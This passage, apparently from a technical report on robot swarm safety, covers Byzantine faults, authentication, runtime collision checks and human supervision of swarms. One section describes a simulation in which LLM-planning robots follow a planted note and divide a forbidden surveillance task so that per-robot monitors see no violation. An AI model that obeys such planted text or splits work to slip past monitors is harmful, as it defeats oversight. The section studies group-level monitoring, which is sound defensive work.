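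Mejias and Roberts list the usual protections in autonomous aircraft, such as several motors and backup flight computers. These work against individual faults, but if a drone's position data were inaccurate, both of its flight computers would receive the same error.

### What these fleets can show

| Event | Drones in show | Drones lost or damaged | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | 427 | Wind above the limit |
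| Orlando, 2024 | 500 | about 48 | Wrong show centre and heading |
| Durham, 2025 | 540 | 1 | Possibly one worn motor |
| Sydney, 2026 | about 1,000 | 89 | Radio interference, according to the operator |

All four fleets were centrally planned, and their drones neither learned nor reacted to their neighbours. The accidents therefore provide no evidence about emergent behaviour or learned controllers. Drones that measured the distance to their neighbours might have avoided some of the collisions in Melbourne, but no local rule would have helped drones that could not fly against the wind.

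Robots in a swarm share inputs, so one fault can reach all of them. Even a thousand robots with decentralised rules get those rules from one file. Insect-scale flyers share more, because much of their control loop runs offboard. If someone enters the orientation of a motion-capture room 7° wrong, every robot in it will have the same error. If one lamp powers the whole group, a blown fuse grounds them all. Insect-scale flyers are also more vulnerable to wind, since the 0.75 g aerobatic robot's estimated top speed is only somewhat above 3 m/s.

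One simple defence is to expose a few robots to a possible hazard before the rest. The Melbourne operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show. Engineers could likewise load a new file onto five robots and fly them first. This test would catch a file that crashes every robot, but it would miss an error that does harm only in a full formation, as the Orlando error may have.

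Another defence is to make the robots differ from one another. If half of them used a different positioning method, interference with one method would leave the other half flying. Building and testing two methods costs more, and at insect scale only one sensor may be light enough to use.

### One robot that misleads the others

Deliberate interference can have the same effect as an accident. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, so that a drone calculates the wrong position without any sign of trouble. In Melbourne, the ATSB ruled out spoofing because the positions on the ground computer matched security-camera footage, which was a valid check only because the cameras did not rely on the satellite signal.

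A Byzantine robot does harm from inside the group. For example, in the row of three robots from the previous section, A and B still turn halfway towards the average heading of their neighbours at every step, but C's compass has jammed, so C always reports 90°.

| Step | A | B | C's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| 1 | 15° | 37.5° | 90° |
| 2 | 26.3° | 45° | 90° |
| 3 | 35.6° | 51.6° | 90° |
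| 20 | 86.3° | 87.4° | 90° |

When C worked correctly, all three robots settled on 37.5°. Now C pulls both of the others to 90°, including A, which can't sense it. C needs no special authority and only has to adjust its heading less than its neighbours do. The effect is the same whether the cause is a jammed compass or an attacker.

One remedy is for each robot to discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging. If five neighbours report 10°, 12°, 14°, 16° and 90°, the plain average is 28.4°, but the average of the middle three is 14°. Any processor that can fly a robot can easily sort five numbers. However, the method needs at least three neighbours. B has only two, so it would have no reports left to average.

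Averages suit headings, but some decisions have to be identical, such as whether to land or carry on. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which gave these faults their name. Suppose A gives an order to B and C, who then tell each other what they heard. B hears "land" from A, but C tells B that A's order was "continue". There are two possibilities:

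- C is lying, and A told both of them to land. B should land, since an honest A's order must stand.
- A is lying, and gave B and C different orders.

B receives exactly the same messages in both cases and can't tell them apart, so it has to land in both. But when A is the liar, C hears "continue" from A and "land" from B, so by the same reasoning it continues. The two honest robots then do different things, and a cleverer program can't prevent this.

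A fourth robot, D, fixes it. B, C and D each pass on A's order and follow the majority of the three versions they hold. If D lies, B and C still each hold two honest copies of the order. If A lies, the other three exchange what they heard truthfully, end up with the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, n robots can tolerate f Byzantine members only if

n ≥ 3f + 1,

so more than two thirds must be honest. A group of 100 can tolerate 33.

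The original method for reaching agreement also needs many messages: 9 for four robots with one liar, 156 for seven with two, and 3,609 for ten with three. Later methods need far fewer, but the two-thirds limit still applies.

The limit also assumes that every robot can communicate with every other, and in a swarm most can't. Suppose 10 of 100 robots are Byzantine, scattered at random, and each robot receives messages from only its six nearest neighbours. A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine robots. An honest robot has about a 1.3 per cent chance of having three or more among its neighbours, so on average about one of the 90 honest robots will have more than its group can tolerate, even though the swarm as a whole is far below the limit.

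If robots sign their messages, the honest ones can in principle agree no matter how many others lie, provided that messages between the honest robots arrive on time. A digital signature is a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. If A signs its orders, C can't forge one, and if A signs two different orders, B and C can detect this by comparing them.

### Authentication, reputation and blockchains

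Authentication means checking who sent a message. The simplest way is to give every robot the same secret key, but then anyone who captures one robot and extracts the key can impersonate all the others. This is a serious weakness for robots that a stranger can pick up off the ground. Giving each pair of robots its own key prevents this but uses more memory. In a swarm of 10,000, each robot would store 9,999 keys, which at 16 bytes each would take up 160 kB of the Crazyflie's 192 kB of memory. Signatures avoid the storage problem, but a common type adds 64 bytes to every message. A position sent as three 4-byte numbers takes 12 bytes, so signing it makes the message more than six times longer.

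Authentication also does not protect against C's jammed compass, because C would sign its wrong heading with a valid key, so robots need some way to judge whether a message is true.

*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), proposes combining the two checks. Robots would authenticate every contact, compare unusual reports with what their neighbours observe, and discount a faulty or hacked robot before its errors spread. TII acknowledges that if every drone has an equal vote, each one needs the same high level of processing and communication. It suggests using a few powerful "mother" drones and many cheap "daughters", with another mother taking over if one fails. This would suit gram-scale robots, which could leave the hard calculations to the mother. But a faulty or hacked mother could mislead all her daughters,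 so the computationally demanding checks would have to be applied to the mothers.

The white paper also discusses programmed self-destruction, modelled on the way diseased cells die. A robot might switch itself off unless it regularly received a signal to continue. This would give solar-powered insect robots the off switch they otherwise lack. However, anyone who jammed the signal could ground the whole swarm, so designers would be introducing one common-cause failure to prevent another.

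In a reputation system, each robot keeps a score for each neighbour. A robot might halve the weight it gives a neighbour each time that neighbour's report contradicts its own sensors, so that after five contradictions the weight is about 3 per cent. This takes little computation, but it can penalise a robot that is correct, such as the first to detect a fire, whose report contradicts every neighbour's sensors. An attacker can also behave well until it has a good reputation, or pretend to be many robots at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

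A blockchain is a record that many computers share and that is hard to alter. It can make false reports and fake identities costly. Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo tested this in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023). Their robots measured a feature of their surroundings and had to agree on its value. Each robot started with a limited number of digital tokens and had to spend some to submit a measurement. A program on the blockchain paid robots whose measurements fitted the consensus, so robots that kept submitting outliers ran out of tokens and lost influence. The method worked with up to 24 physical robots, and the researchers simulated more than 100.

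Those were wheeled robots a few centimetres across, and each carried a Raspberry Pi computer with over 2,500 times the Crazyflie's working memory. The blockchain also grows over time. If 100 robots each add one 100-byte entry a minute, it reaches 600 kB in an hour, three times what the Crazyflie can hold. Insect-scale robots would have to store the blockchain offboard and depend on a radio link to reach it.

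None of these defences works against a fault that all the robots share. Agreement methods protect an honest majority from a faulty minority, but if all the robots have the same wrong map, they will authenticate correctly, earn good reputations and agree with one another.

### One flaw in thousands of consumer robots

Identical products can share security flaws. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several walking robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the four-legged Go2, which weighs about 15 kg, and the humanoid G1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi, and the robots shared the same built-in keys. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot, which could then compromise others within Bluetooth range without further human help. The researchers identified this spread as a possibility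 but did not report an outbreak. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to its robots.

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller, found that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 others in 24 countries, The Verge reported. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and seen floor plans of their owners' homes. The servers had correctly authenticated him as a customer but had not checked his authorisation, meaning which robots he was allowed to use. DJI said that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two updates, on 8 and 10 February. The Verge reported that some lesser problems were still unfixed.

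The central server that exposed thousands of vacuums also let DJI repair them quickly, without any action by their owners. Unitree's flaw was on the robots, so each one stayed vulnerable until it received an update. Update channels also need protection, because a faulty or malicious update could reach every robot that accepts it. Manufacturers can sign updates and release them to a small group of robots first.

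Today's insect-scale robots are hard to hack remotely, mainly because they are tethered laboratory machines that give an attacker little to connect to. If growers eventually release thousands of them, the computer that loads their software would be the obvious target. Robots too simple to receive updates would be safe from malicious updates, but their owners would have to collect them by hand to fix a flaw.

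## Checking for collisions during flight

A wrong file, a gust or a badly trained controller can put a drone on a collision course. A check during flight can help in all three cases because it depends only on where the drone is and where it could go next. The best outdoor evidence comes from a swarm of eight drones that probably weighed 1 to 3 kg each. Other tests used palm-sized drones in rooms with tracking cameras, and none of the tests used an insect-scale robot.

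### A capable controller, a simple check and a fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. A capable controller that nobody has proved safe flies the robot. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors, and if the command is dangerous, a simpler backup changes it or takes over. Engineers can then retrain or replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof, whereas a proof about a neural network covers only that network.

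The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't stop in time. The distance needed to stop is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the braking deceleration. A drone at 5 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 3.1 m, so a monitor that waits until the drone is 2 m from a tree acts too late for it to stop.

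Proving in advance that the backup controller always works can be as hard as proving that the main one does. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. The monitor accepts a new command only if it can confirm that the robot will still have a safe way out afterwards. These checks need more computing during flight, when small robots have the least to spare.

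Doing the hard calculations in advance makes the decision to switch to a backup controller much faster. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated beforehand the states from which a wheeled robot's backup controllers could recover. The decision then took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times as long, and a designer has to allow for the slowest.

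The fallback must also suit the place. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* cites the Melbourne show, where drones attempted emergency landings over water. Landing is sensible over a field but not over water, so software that uses landing as its fallback needs information about what is below the drone.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula that limits how fast a robot may approach danger. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The robot may use only commands for which

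dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the region, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the proof that, under some mild mathematical conditions, a robot that starts inside the region and always obeys this rule stays inside.

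Suppose a drone must stay 0.2 m from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 0.2 m, and let α(h) = 2h. The drone may approach the wall at no more than 2h metres per second, which is 2 m/s at a distance of 1.2 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m. If it always approaches at this maximum speed, h shrinks exponentially, as does the height of a landing honeybee.

The check usually works as a filter. If the controller commands 1.5 m/s at a distance of 0.7 m, where the limit is 1 m/s, the filter lowers the command to 1 m/s. It leaves a command of 0.5 m/s unchanged. In general, it picks the permitted command closest to the controller's original one.

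A real drone changes its speed indirectly. Its rotors tilt the body, the tilt produces acceleration, and the acceleration changes its speed and position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for this whole chain. Its filter ran onboard 250 times a second and steered a quadrotor past nine obstacles in three flights without a collision. But the drone carried a powerful Nvidia computer, and motion-capture cameras supplied its position.

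With many drones, the rules can contradict one another. A drone with neighbours closing in on both sides may have to move right to satisfy one rule and left to satisfy another. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why having more drones makes this more likely. Every pair of drones adds a rule, but each drone adds only three numbers the software can adjust. Seven drones have 21 rules and 21 adjustable numbers, while 150 drones have 11,175 rules and only 450 adjustable numbers.

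Their method adds a further rule that steers drones away from such contradictions. In simulations of 150 drones converging on one point, 95.9 per cent reached their destinations without colliding, compared with 91.6 and 94.0 per cent for two older methods. About six of the 150 drones therefore still failed. The mathematical guarantee holds only while a permitted command exists, which is not always the case in a dense crowd. No drones collided in the physical tests, which used four, six and eight small drones tracked by motion capture.

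### Predicting where each drone could be

Barrier functions restrict the next command. A reachable-set check instead predicts several seconds of flight and intervenes only if two predictions meet. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, put such a check on a real outdoor swarm. Every half-second, each drone does the following:

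1. It calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds.
2. It broadcasts the box, along with the time at which the prediction expires.
3. It discards any expired boxes it has received and tests the others for overlap with its own.
4. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The box starts from the drone's measured position and velocity, allowing for errors of 1.5 m in position and 1.5 m/s in velocity. For a drone flying in a straight line at a constant 10 m/s, the box runs from 1.5 m behind it to 1.5 + 4 × 11.5 = 47.5 m ahead.

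Acceleration makes the calculation harder because the speed changes during the 4 seconds. The software divides the time into steps and assumes the highest possible speed throughout each step. Ignoring measurement error, a drone that starts from rest and accelerates at 1 m/s² actually travels 8 m in 4 seconds.

| Steps | Speed assumed in each step | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 4 s | 4 m/s | 16 m |
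| 2 steps of 2 s | 2, 4 m/s | 12 m |
| 4 steps of 1 s | 1, 2, 3, 4 m/s | 10 m |
| 8 steps of 0.5 s | 0.5, 1, 1.5 … 4 m/s | 9 m |

Halving the step halves the excess, and the estimate never falls below the true distance. The software can therefore stop after any round and still have a usable box. A looser box only causes more false alarms. Phillips and colleagues show two drones whose boxes overlap after 1 millisecond of calculation but not after 50, although the drones' positions and speeds are the same in both cases.

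The researchers set a limit of 5 milliseconds per calculation. In the first set of flights, the software began another round whenever any time was left, and some calculations took 16 milliseconds. For the second set, the researchers fitted a formula to predict whether the next round would finish in time. According to the formula, three rounds take about 3 milliseconds and a fourth would bring the total to 5.7. The longest calculation in the second set took 5.3 milliseconds.

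Even a tight box can include a lot of space the drone won't enter. A drone flying diagonally at 10 m/s passes through a narrow strip 40 m long in 4 seconds, but a box with sides facing north and east has to be about 28 m by 28 m to contain that strip, which is a tenth of the 7,800 m² test area. The box also covers all 4 seconds at once, so two drones that would cross the same point 3 seconds apart still set off the alarm. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, therefore labels an overlap "uncertain", not "collision".

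### Eight drones outdoors

The eight identical quadrotors were 450-size, meaning their opposite motors were roughly 45 cm apart. Each carried a flight controller, a Raspberry Pi 4 computer to run the check, a GPS receiver that updated eight times a second, and a low-power XBee radio for exchanging boxes. A separate long-range radio connected each drone to the ground station. The researchers had first written the software in Python, which was too slow, and had found that the radios made a centralised version too unreliable.

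The drones flew a simple mission tracking a target on the ground. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point at the same height, imitating a faulty swarm controller. The drones detected every impending collision an average of 3.2 seconds before it would have happened, and none collided.

A complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, of which broadcasting took roughly 300 to 500. In Tran and colleagues' earlier test with eight quadcopters, over a nearly ideal network, the whole process took 18 to 29 milliseconds.

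Suppose two drones fly towards each other at 5 m/s each. The gap between them shrinks by 40 m over the 4-second look-ahead and by about 5 m during one check. A warning 3.2 seconds before collision leaves 32 m between them. If each drone can brake at 4 m/s², they need a gap of just over 6 m to stop, so the margin is comfortable.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the paper's figure of 140 counts. The abstract gives 140 vehicle flights, so one flight of eight drones counts as eight, and six such flights account for 48 of the total. The results section reports detecting "all 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision". Each attempt sent the whole group to one point, so this figure probably also counts vehicle flights, not separate experiments.

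If all 140 were independent trials, a perfect record would rule out a failure rate above about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If each of the six perfect swarm flights counts as one trial, the record rules out only a rate above about 39 per cent. The correct upper bound lies between these figures, because drones in one flight share the weather, the radio channel and the software. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, which an operator would want to know before letting the check interrupt a mission.

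### Lost and late messages

On average, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues call this loss rate "dangerously high" for a safety-critical system. Their remedy is to repeat messages. If 40 per cent of messages are lost at random, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent.

This works only if losses are independent and the messages arrive in time. A jammed radio band, or a drone's body obstructing its antenna, could easily block five messages in a row. Messages can also arrive too late. With one message every half-second, the fifth leaves 2 seconds after the first. If it takes half a second to arrive, 1.5 seconds remain before the collision. But the longest delay in the second set of flights was 2.8 seconds, and a fifth message delayed that long would arrive 0.8 seconds after the collision.

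The paper's formula for the interval between messages hides this. It is

interval = (delay + look-ahead) / 4,

but delay uses up warning time, so the formula should subtract it. With a 2.8-second delay, the published version allows 1.7 seconds between messages, and the fifth wouldn't even leave until 6.8 seconds after the first. Subtracting the delay gives 0.3 seconds, with no time left for braking. The half-second interval used in the flights was short enough for typical delays but not for the worst ones.

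Identical radios also performed differently. In the first set of flights, the longest delays were 0.9 to 1 second for two of the drones and about 0.6 seconds for the other six. The researchers didn't find out why.

### From eight drones to five hundred

If every drone broadcasts to every other, a swarm of n drones receives n(n − 1) messages in each round. Eight drones receive 8 × 7 = 56, and 500 would receive 500 × 499 = 249,500, though each drone would have to process only the 499 it receives.

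Phillips and colleagues calculate that the Raspberry Pi could handle boxes from a swarm of 3,968 drones, based on timings from the first set of flights. The overlap test took longer in the second set, and the same formula gives a limit of about 630 with those timings.

The radio channel would reach its limit sooner. A three-dimensional box with limits on both position and speed needs twelve numbers, or 48 bytes at 4 bytes each. A low-power radio sending at a typical 250 kilobits a second would take about 1.5 milliseconds to transmit them. Five hundred drones sending one after another without gaps would need 0.77 seconds, longer than the half-second round, even without addresses and timestamps. If the drones didn't take turns, their messages would also collide. The researchers recommend assigning each drone a time slot, which prevents message collisions but doesn't reduce the total time needed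 to send the messages.

Drones could instead send their boxes only to others close enough to hit within the next few seconds. Two drones that each fly at up to 10 m/s can't meet within 4 seconds if they start more than 80 m apart. Radios with a range just over 80 m would let distant parts of the swarm share a channel. This would help a swarm spread over a large farm, but not 500 drones in one small field.

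### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that their method never overlooks a possible collision if the position error stays within the stated limit, the model of the drone's motion is right, and usable messages arrive from drones whose clocks roughly agree. The proof also assumes that each drone sends its true box, so a Byzantine robot that sent a false one could make the method miss a collision.

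The motion model is the weakest of these assumptions. The outdoor version projects the drone's current velocity and acceleration forward, but a drone can change its acceleration at any moment, so the box does not contain every path it could take. For a drone flying straight, with allowances of 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s for errors in sideways position and speed, the box extends 7.5 m to each side after 4 seconds. If the drone suddenly accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², it leaves the box after about 2.2 seconds. The next calculation will include the turn, so the turn more often shortens the warning than removes it.

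The guarantee also doesn't cover trees, birds, people, aircraft that don't broadcast boxes, or anything that happens after the drone brakes. Hovering is safe in still air with a charged battery, but it would not have saved the Melbourne drones from the wind.

The allowance for position error also sets a minimum spacing. With 1.5 m of error in every direction, even a stationary drone's box is at least 3 m wide. The Melbourne drones flew within about 1.5 m of each other, so this check would have stopped the show before the drones formed their first picture. Show drones would need a smaller allowance based on their more accurate positioning, and it would have to grow whenever they lost their radio corrections.

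### Why so few tests happen outdoors

These problems don't arise in most swarm research because it includes no outdoor experiments. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers, published at four robotics and control conferences over the previous five years, that presented new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or assigning them tasks. Only 8 per cent (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent (about three) tested more than three drones outdoors.

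Outdoor tests are difficult partly because one broken drone can spoil them. In *Student of NSRI* (Ideus, 2023), Phillips says his laboratory can often get a single drone to work 95 per cent of the time. Ten such drones would all work only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Each battery lasts at most 20 minutes, so the crew has little time to fix a drone that fails.

More recent work shows the same gap between indoor and outdoor tests. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports flights of 15 Crazyflies indoors under motion capture, but only four larger drones outdoors. The outdoor drones' computers were also limited to evaluating fewer possible paths in each control cycle than the workstation used for simulation.

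### When every robot obeys and the group doesn't

Avoiding collisions is a rule about pairs of robots, but other rules apply to the whole group. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a surveillance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle, each using a language model to plan its tasks. The group was not allowed to assemble a full profile of one facility. The planners received a planted note with instructions to divide up the job. One robot then recorded the coordinates, another took pictures, a third identified communications equipment and the fourth mapped access routes.

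Every robot stayed within its own limits, so the four individual monitors reported no violations. A monitor that combined their reports detected the forbidden profile and two other violations. In one of these, the robots together sent 1,200 bytes by radio, exceeding the group's limit of 900, although each sent at most 300, below its own limit of 500.

A group monitor depends on reports that may not arrive, so Kekatos and colleagues let theirs return "unknown" as well as "violation" and "no violation". They tested four kinds of forbidden activity, each with no fault, with one lost report and with one jammed robot. An ordinary central monitor wrongly reported "no violation" nine times, while the monitor that tracked missing reports never did. The tests were simulations and assumed that the robots' reports were honest.

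The outdoor collision check has no such third answer in practice. Its collision flag starts as "false" and stays that way if no usable message arrives, so a missing message has the same effect as an all-clear. Making the drones brake whenever a message is missing would be safer, but these radios lose far too many messages for that to work. With 40 per cent losses, the chance that a drone hears from all seven others in a round is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent. Even if it braked only after missing five messages in a row from the same neighbour, it would stop about every 12 seconds.

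### Lighter alternatives

Phillips and colleagues don't give their drones' mass, but the masses of similar drones give a rough idea. A quadrotor in *Reconfigurable formations of quadrotors on Lissajous curves for surveillance applications* (2018) carries a Raspberry Pi and weighs 1.18 kg. A drone in *PACNav* (2023) has a 450-size frame and a heavier computer, and weighs 2.6 kg. They are about 900 and 2,000 times as heavy as the 1.29 g flapping robot.

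Even a 7 mg processor could probably run a rough version of the box calculation, which needs only a few dozen multiplications. Communication and position estimation are the main obstacles. The 1.29 g robot has no radio for exchanging boxes, and its position estimate can drift by 30 cm in a minute. Boxes large enough to allow for that error would nearly always overlap inside a half-metre flight volume.

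Spacing rules need less equipment, because a robot only has to react to nearby objects. Zango and Lan report that simple rules are standard on drones with very small processors. A Crazyflie, for example, can follow walls and avoid obstacles using four laser sensors that each measure a single distance. Spacing rules also work outdoors on larger machines. In *A Minimalistic 3D Self-Organized UAV Flocking Approach for Desert Exploration* (2024), nine quadcopters flocked over dunes, either by exchanging positions or by using cameras to recognise one another's ultraviolet lights, which still works if the radio fails.

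Designers can calculate the minimum spacing in advance from the worst case. Suppose two 1.29 g robots fly towards each other, each at 0.68 m/s. If they react after 0.1 seconds and brake at 2 m/s², both assumed figures, each needs about 18 cm to stop. They must detect each other when they are at least 37 cm apart, plus their own size and any sensor error. Four more of the robot's 13 mg distance sensors, pointing sideways, would add 52 mg, which the tethered version could lift. Nobody has tested this, and a small robot could pass undetected between the narrow beams.

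Checks at a base station suit laboratory robots better. In *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025), a Crazyflie flew around a chair while a ground computer corrected its commands, because the drone can lift only 15 g, too little for a depth sensor. For insect-scale flyers, the motion-capture computer already has every robot's position and could compare all 124,750 pairs in a group of 500 without messages from the robots.

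The weakness is the computer's link to the robots, which made the centralised version unreliable outdoors. Each robot would need a fallback for when commands stop arriving. A gram-scale robot could cut its power and fall, as long as nothing below could trap it or suck it in.

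## Human supervision of many small robots

A person can steer one small robot with a joystick, as an operator did when the 1.29 g flapping robot flew to a sunflower. An operator with ten robots has to attend to each in turn, and one with a thousand can manage only the group as a whole. People react too slowly to stop a robot from tipping over or hitting its neighbour, so automatic controllers and collision checks have to do that. The supervisor's job is to set goals, notice what the designers didn't expect and decide when to stop.

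The evidence comes from simulated swarms, drones and wheeled robots that mostly weigh a kilogram or more, and driverless cars. The calculation of how many robots one person can attend to applies to robots of any size, but the right way to stop them depends on their size.

### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention:

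fan-out = (neglect time ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 5 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 60/5 + 1 = 13. While the first robot works alone for a minute, the operator spends 5 seconds on each of the other twelve and returns to the first just as it needs help.

Real requests arrive at irregular intervals. In a standard queueing model where both times vary randomly around those averages, a robot that needs help waits about 12 seconds. About ten of the 13 robots are working alone at any moment, instead of 12. If all 13 need help at the same moment, the last one waits a full minute. A wheeled robot can usually sit still for that long, but a hovering Crazyflie would use about a seventh of its battery.

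The two times in the formula also depend on the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interventions get harder as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If that adds 5 seconds to each intervention, the fan-out falls from 13 to 7. They also point out that slowing a robot raises its neglect time. Halving the speed in the example might raise the fan-out to 25, but 24 robots working alone at half speed do no more work than 12 at full speed.

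Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage in practice. The models use one number for neglect time, but how long a robot can work alone may differ from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who checks every robot after 30 seconds, when it could have worked alone for 60, can handle only seven robots.

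The number of robots can also change during a mission. In Hunt, Landowska and colleagues' *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Compared with a swarm that had stayed the same size, people tended to rate the effort as the same or higher when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, and the same or lower when it had just grown by two. These effects were modest and disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell after increases that large.

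An operator who has just lost a few robots may therefore not feel relief for a while. Hunt and colleagues suggest using large changes in swarm size to reset the operator's attention, but this seems hard to arrange when the changes come from robots breaking down. They also acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone, leaving people to handle new problems.

### When every robot asks for help at once

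On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. The taxis, though not small robots, relied on a limited number of people to answer their requests.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

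The company's explanation of the cause is plausible. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". But Waymo's post leaves out how bad the disruption was. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

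Outsiders can't calculate Waymo's fan-out because they don't know how often its cars need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 assistance agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their cars need help.

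At 30 seconds per request, one agent can look after 43 cars only if each car goes about 21 minutes between requests. If a power cut shortens that gap to three minutes for every car, the same agent can look after seven.

The formula also assumes that each robot's problem is separate. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrived might not clear such a jam, because the car at the front may have to move first. The same would be true of a swarm stuck at a narrow gap.

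Waymo responded by sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for human confirmation. This should work for the next power cut. But it also leaves more decisions to the software in the unusual conditions for which Waymo had introduced the human check, and it won't help when many cars meet the same unanticipated problem.

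### Commanding the group

Operators can avoid the queue by sending commands to the whole swarm. They can change its goal, for example from searching a field to gathering at the field's edge, and let the robots work out which one goes where. They can also change a parameter in the robots' rules, such as the keep-apart distance that left robots stuck in front of a gap in a hedge.

The operator can also steer a few leader robots and let the others follow by their ordinary rules. The Byzantine robot with the jammed compass led its neighbours in the same way. The more easily a swarm follows a leader, the more easily a faulty or hacked robot can mislead it, unless the robots can check who is leading.

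The last way is to change the surroundings, for instance by moving a beacon that the robots head towards. This suits very small robots because they may not need a radio. But it is imprecise, since a change in the light or the magnetic field affects every robot within reach.

The number of robots still matters when an operator commands them as a group. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people playing an online game used simple simulated robots to push an object through a maze. Their completion times suggested that the task had a best number of robots, beyond which adding more no longer helped.

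### Why it can help to wait

A swarm can do better when its operator ignores it for a while, contrary to the assumption behind fan-out that a robot does worse the longer it is ignored. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it another command.

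In one experiment, people directed a swarm to search for targets despite a communication delay. The delay made the swarm harder to control, and a display that predicted the robots' movements helped remove this effect. There was also evidence that giving the swarm time to settle helped. Operators took advantage of this in two ways that worked equally well, so the result doesn't establish a single correct timing for commands.

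An early command can do harm. The three robots in a row described above start with headings of 0°, 30° and 90°, which gradually converge. The operator wants them to hold their headings and fly 10 m across a field. In this example, the robots start close together and lose contact if they are more than 5 m apart.

| Command arrives after | Angle between A and C | Distance between A and C after 10 m |
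|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 90° | 14 m |
| 1 step | 45° | 7.7 m |
| 2 steps | 22.5° | 3.9 m |
| 3 steps | 11.2° | 2.0 m |

An operator who waits for two steps keeps the group together, while one who sends the same command at once splits it.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of swarms with linear equations of motion, and showed how to calculate the best moment to send a command. In a later study, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), people learned to time their commands close to that moment. Displays that showed more clearly how close the robots were to agreement could improve people's timing.

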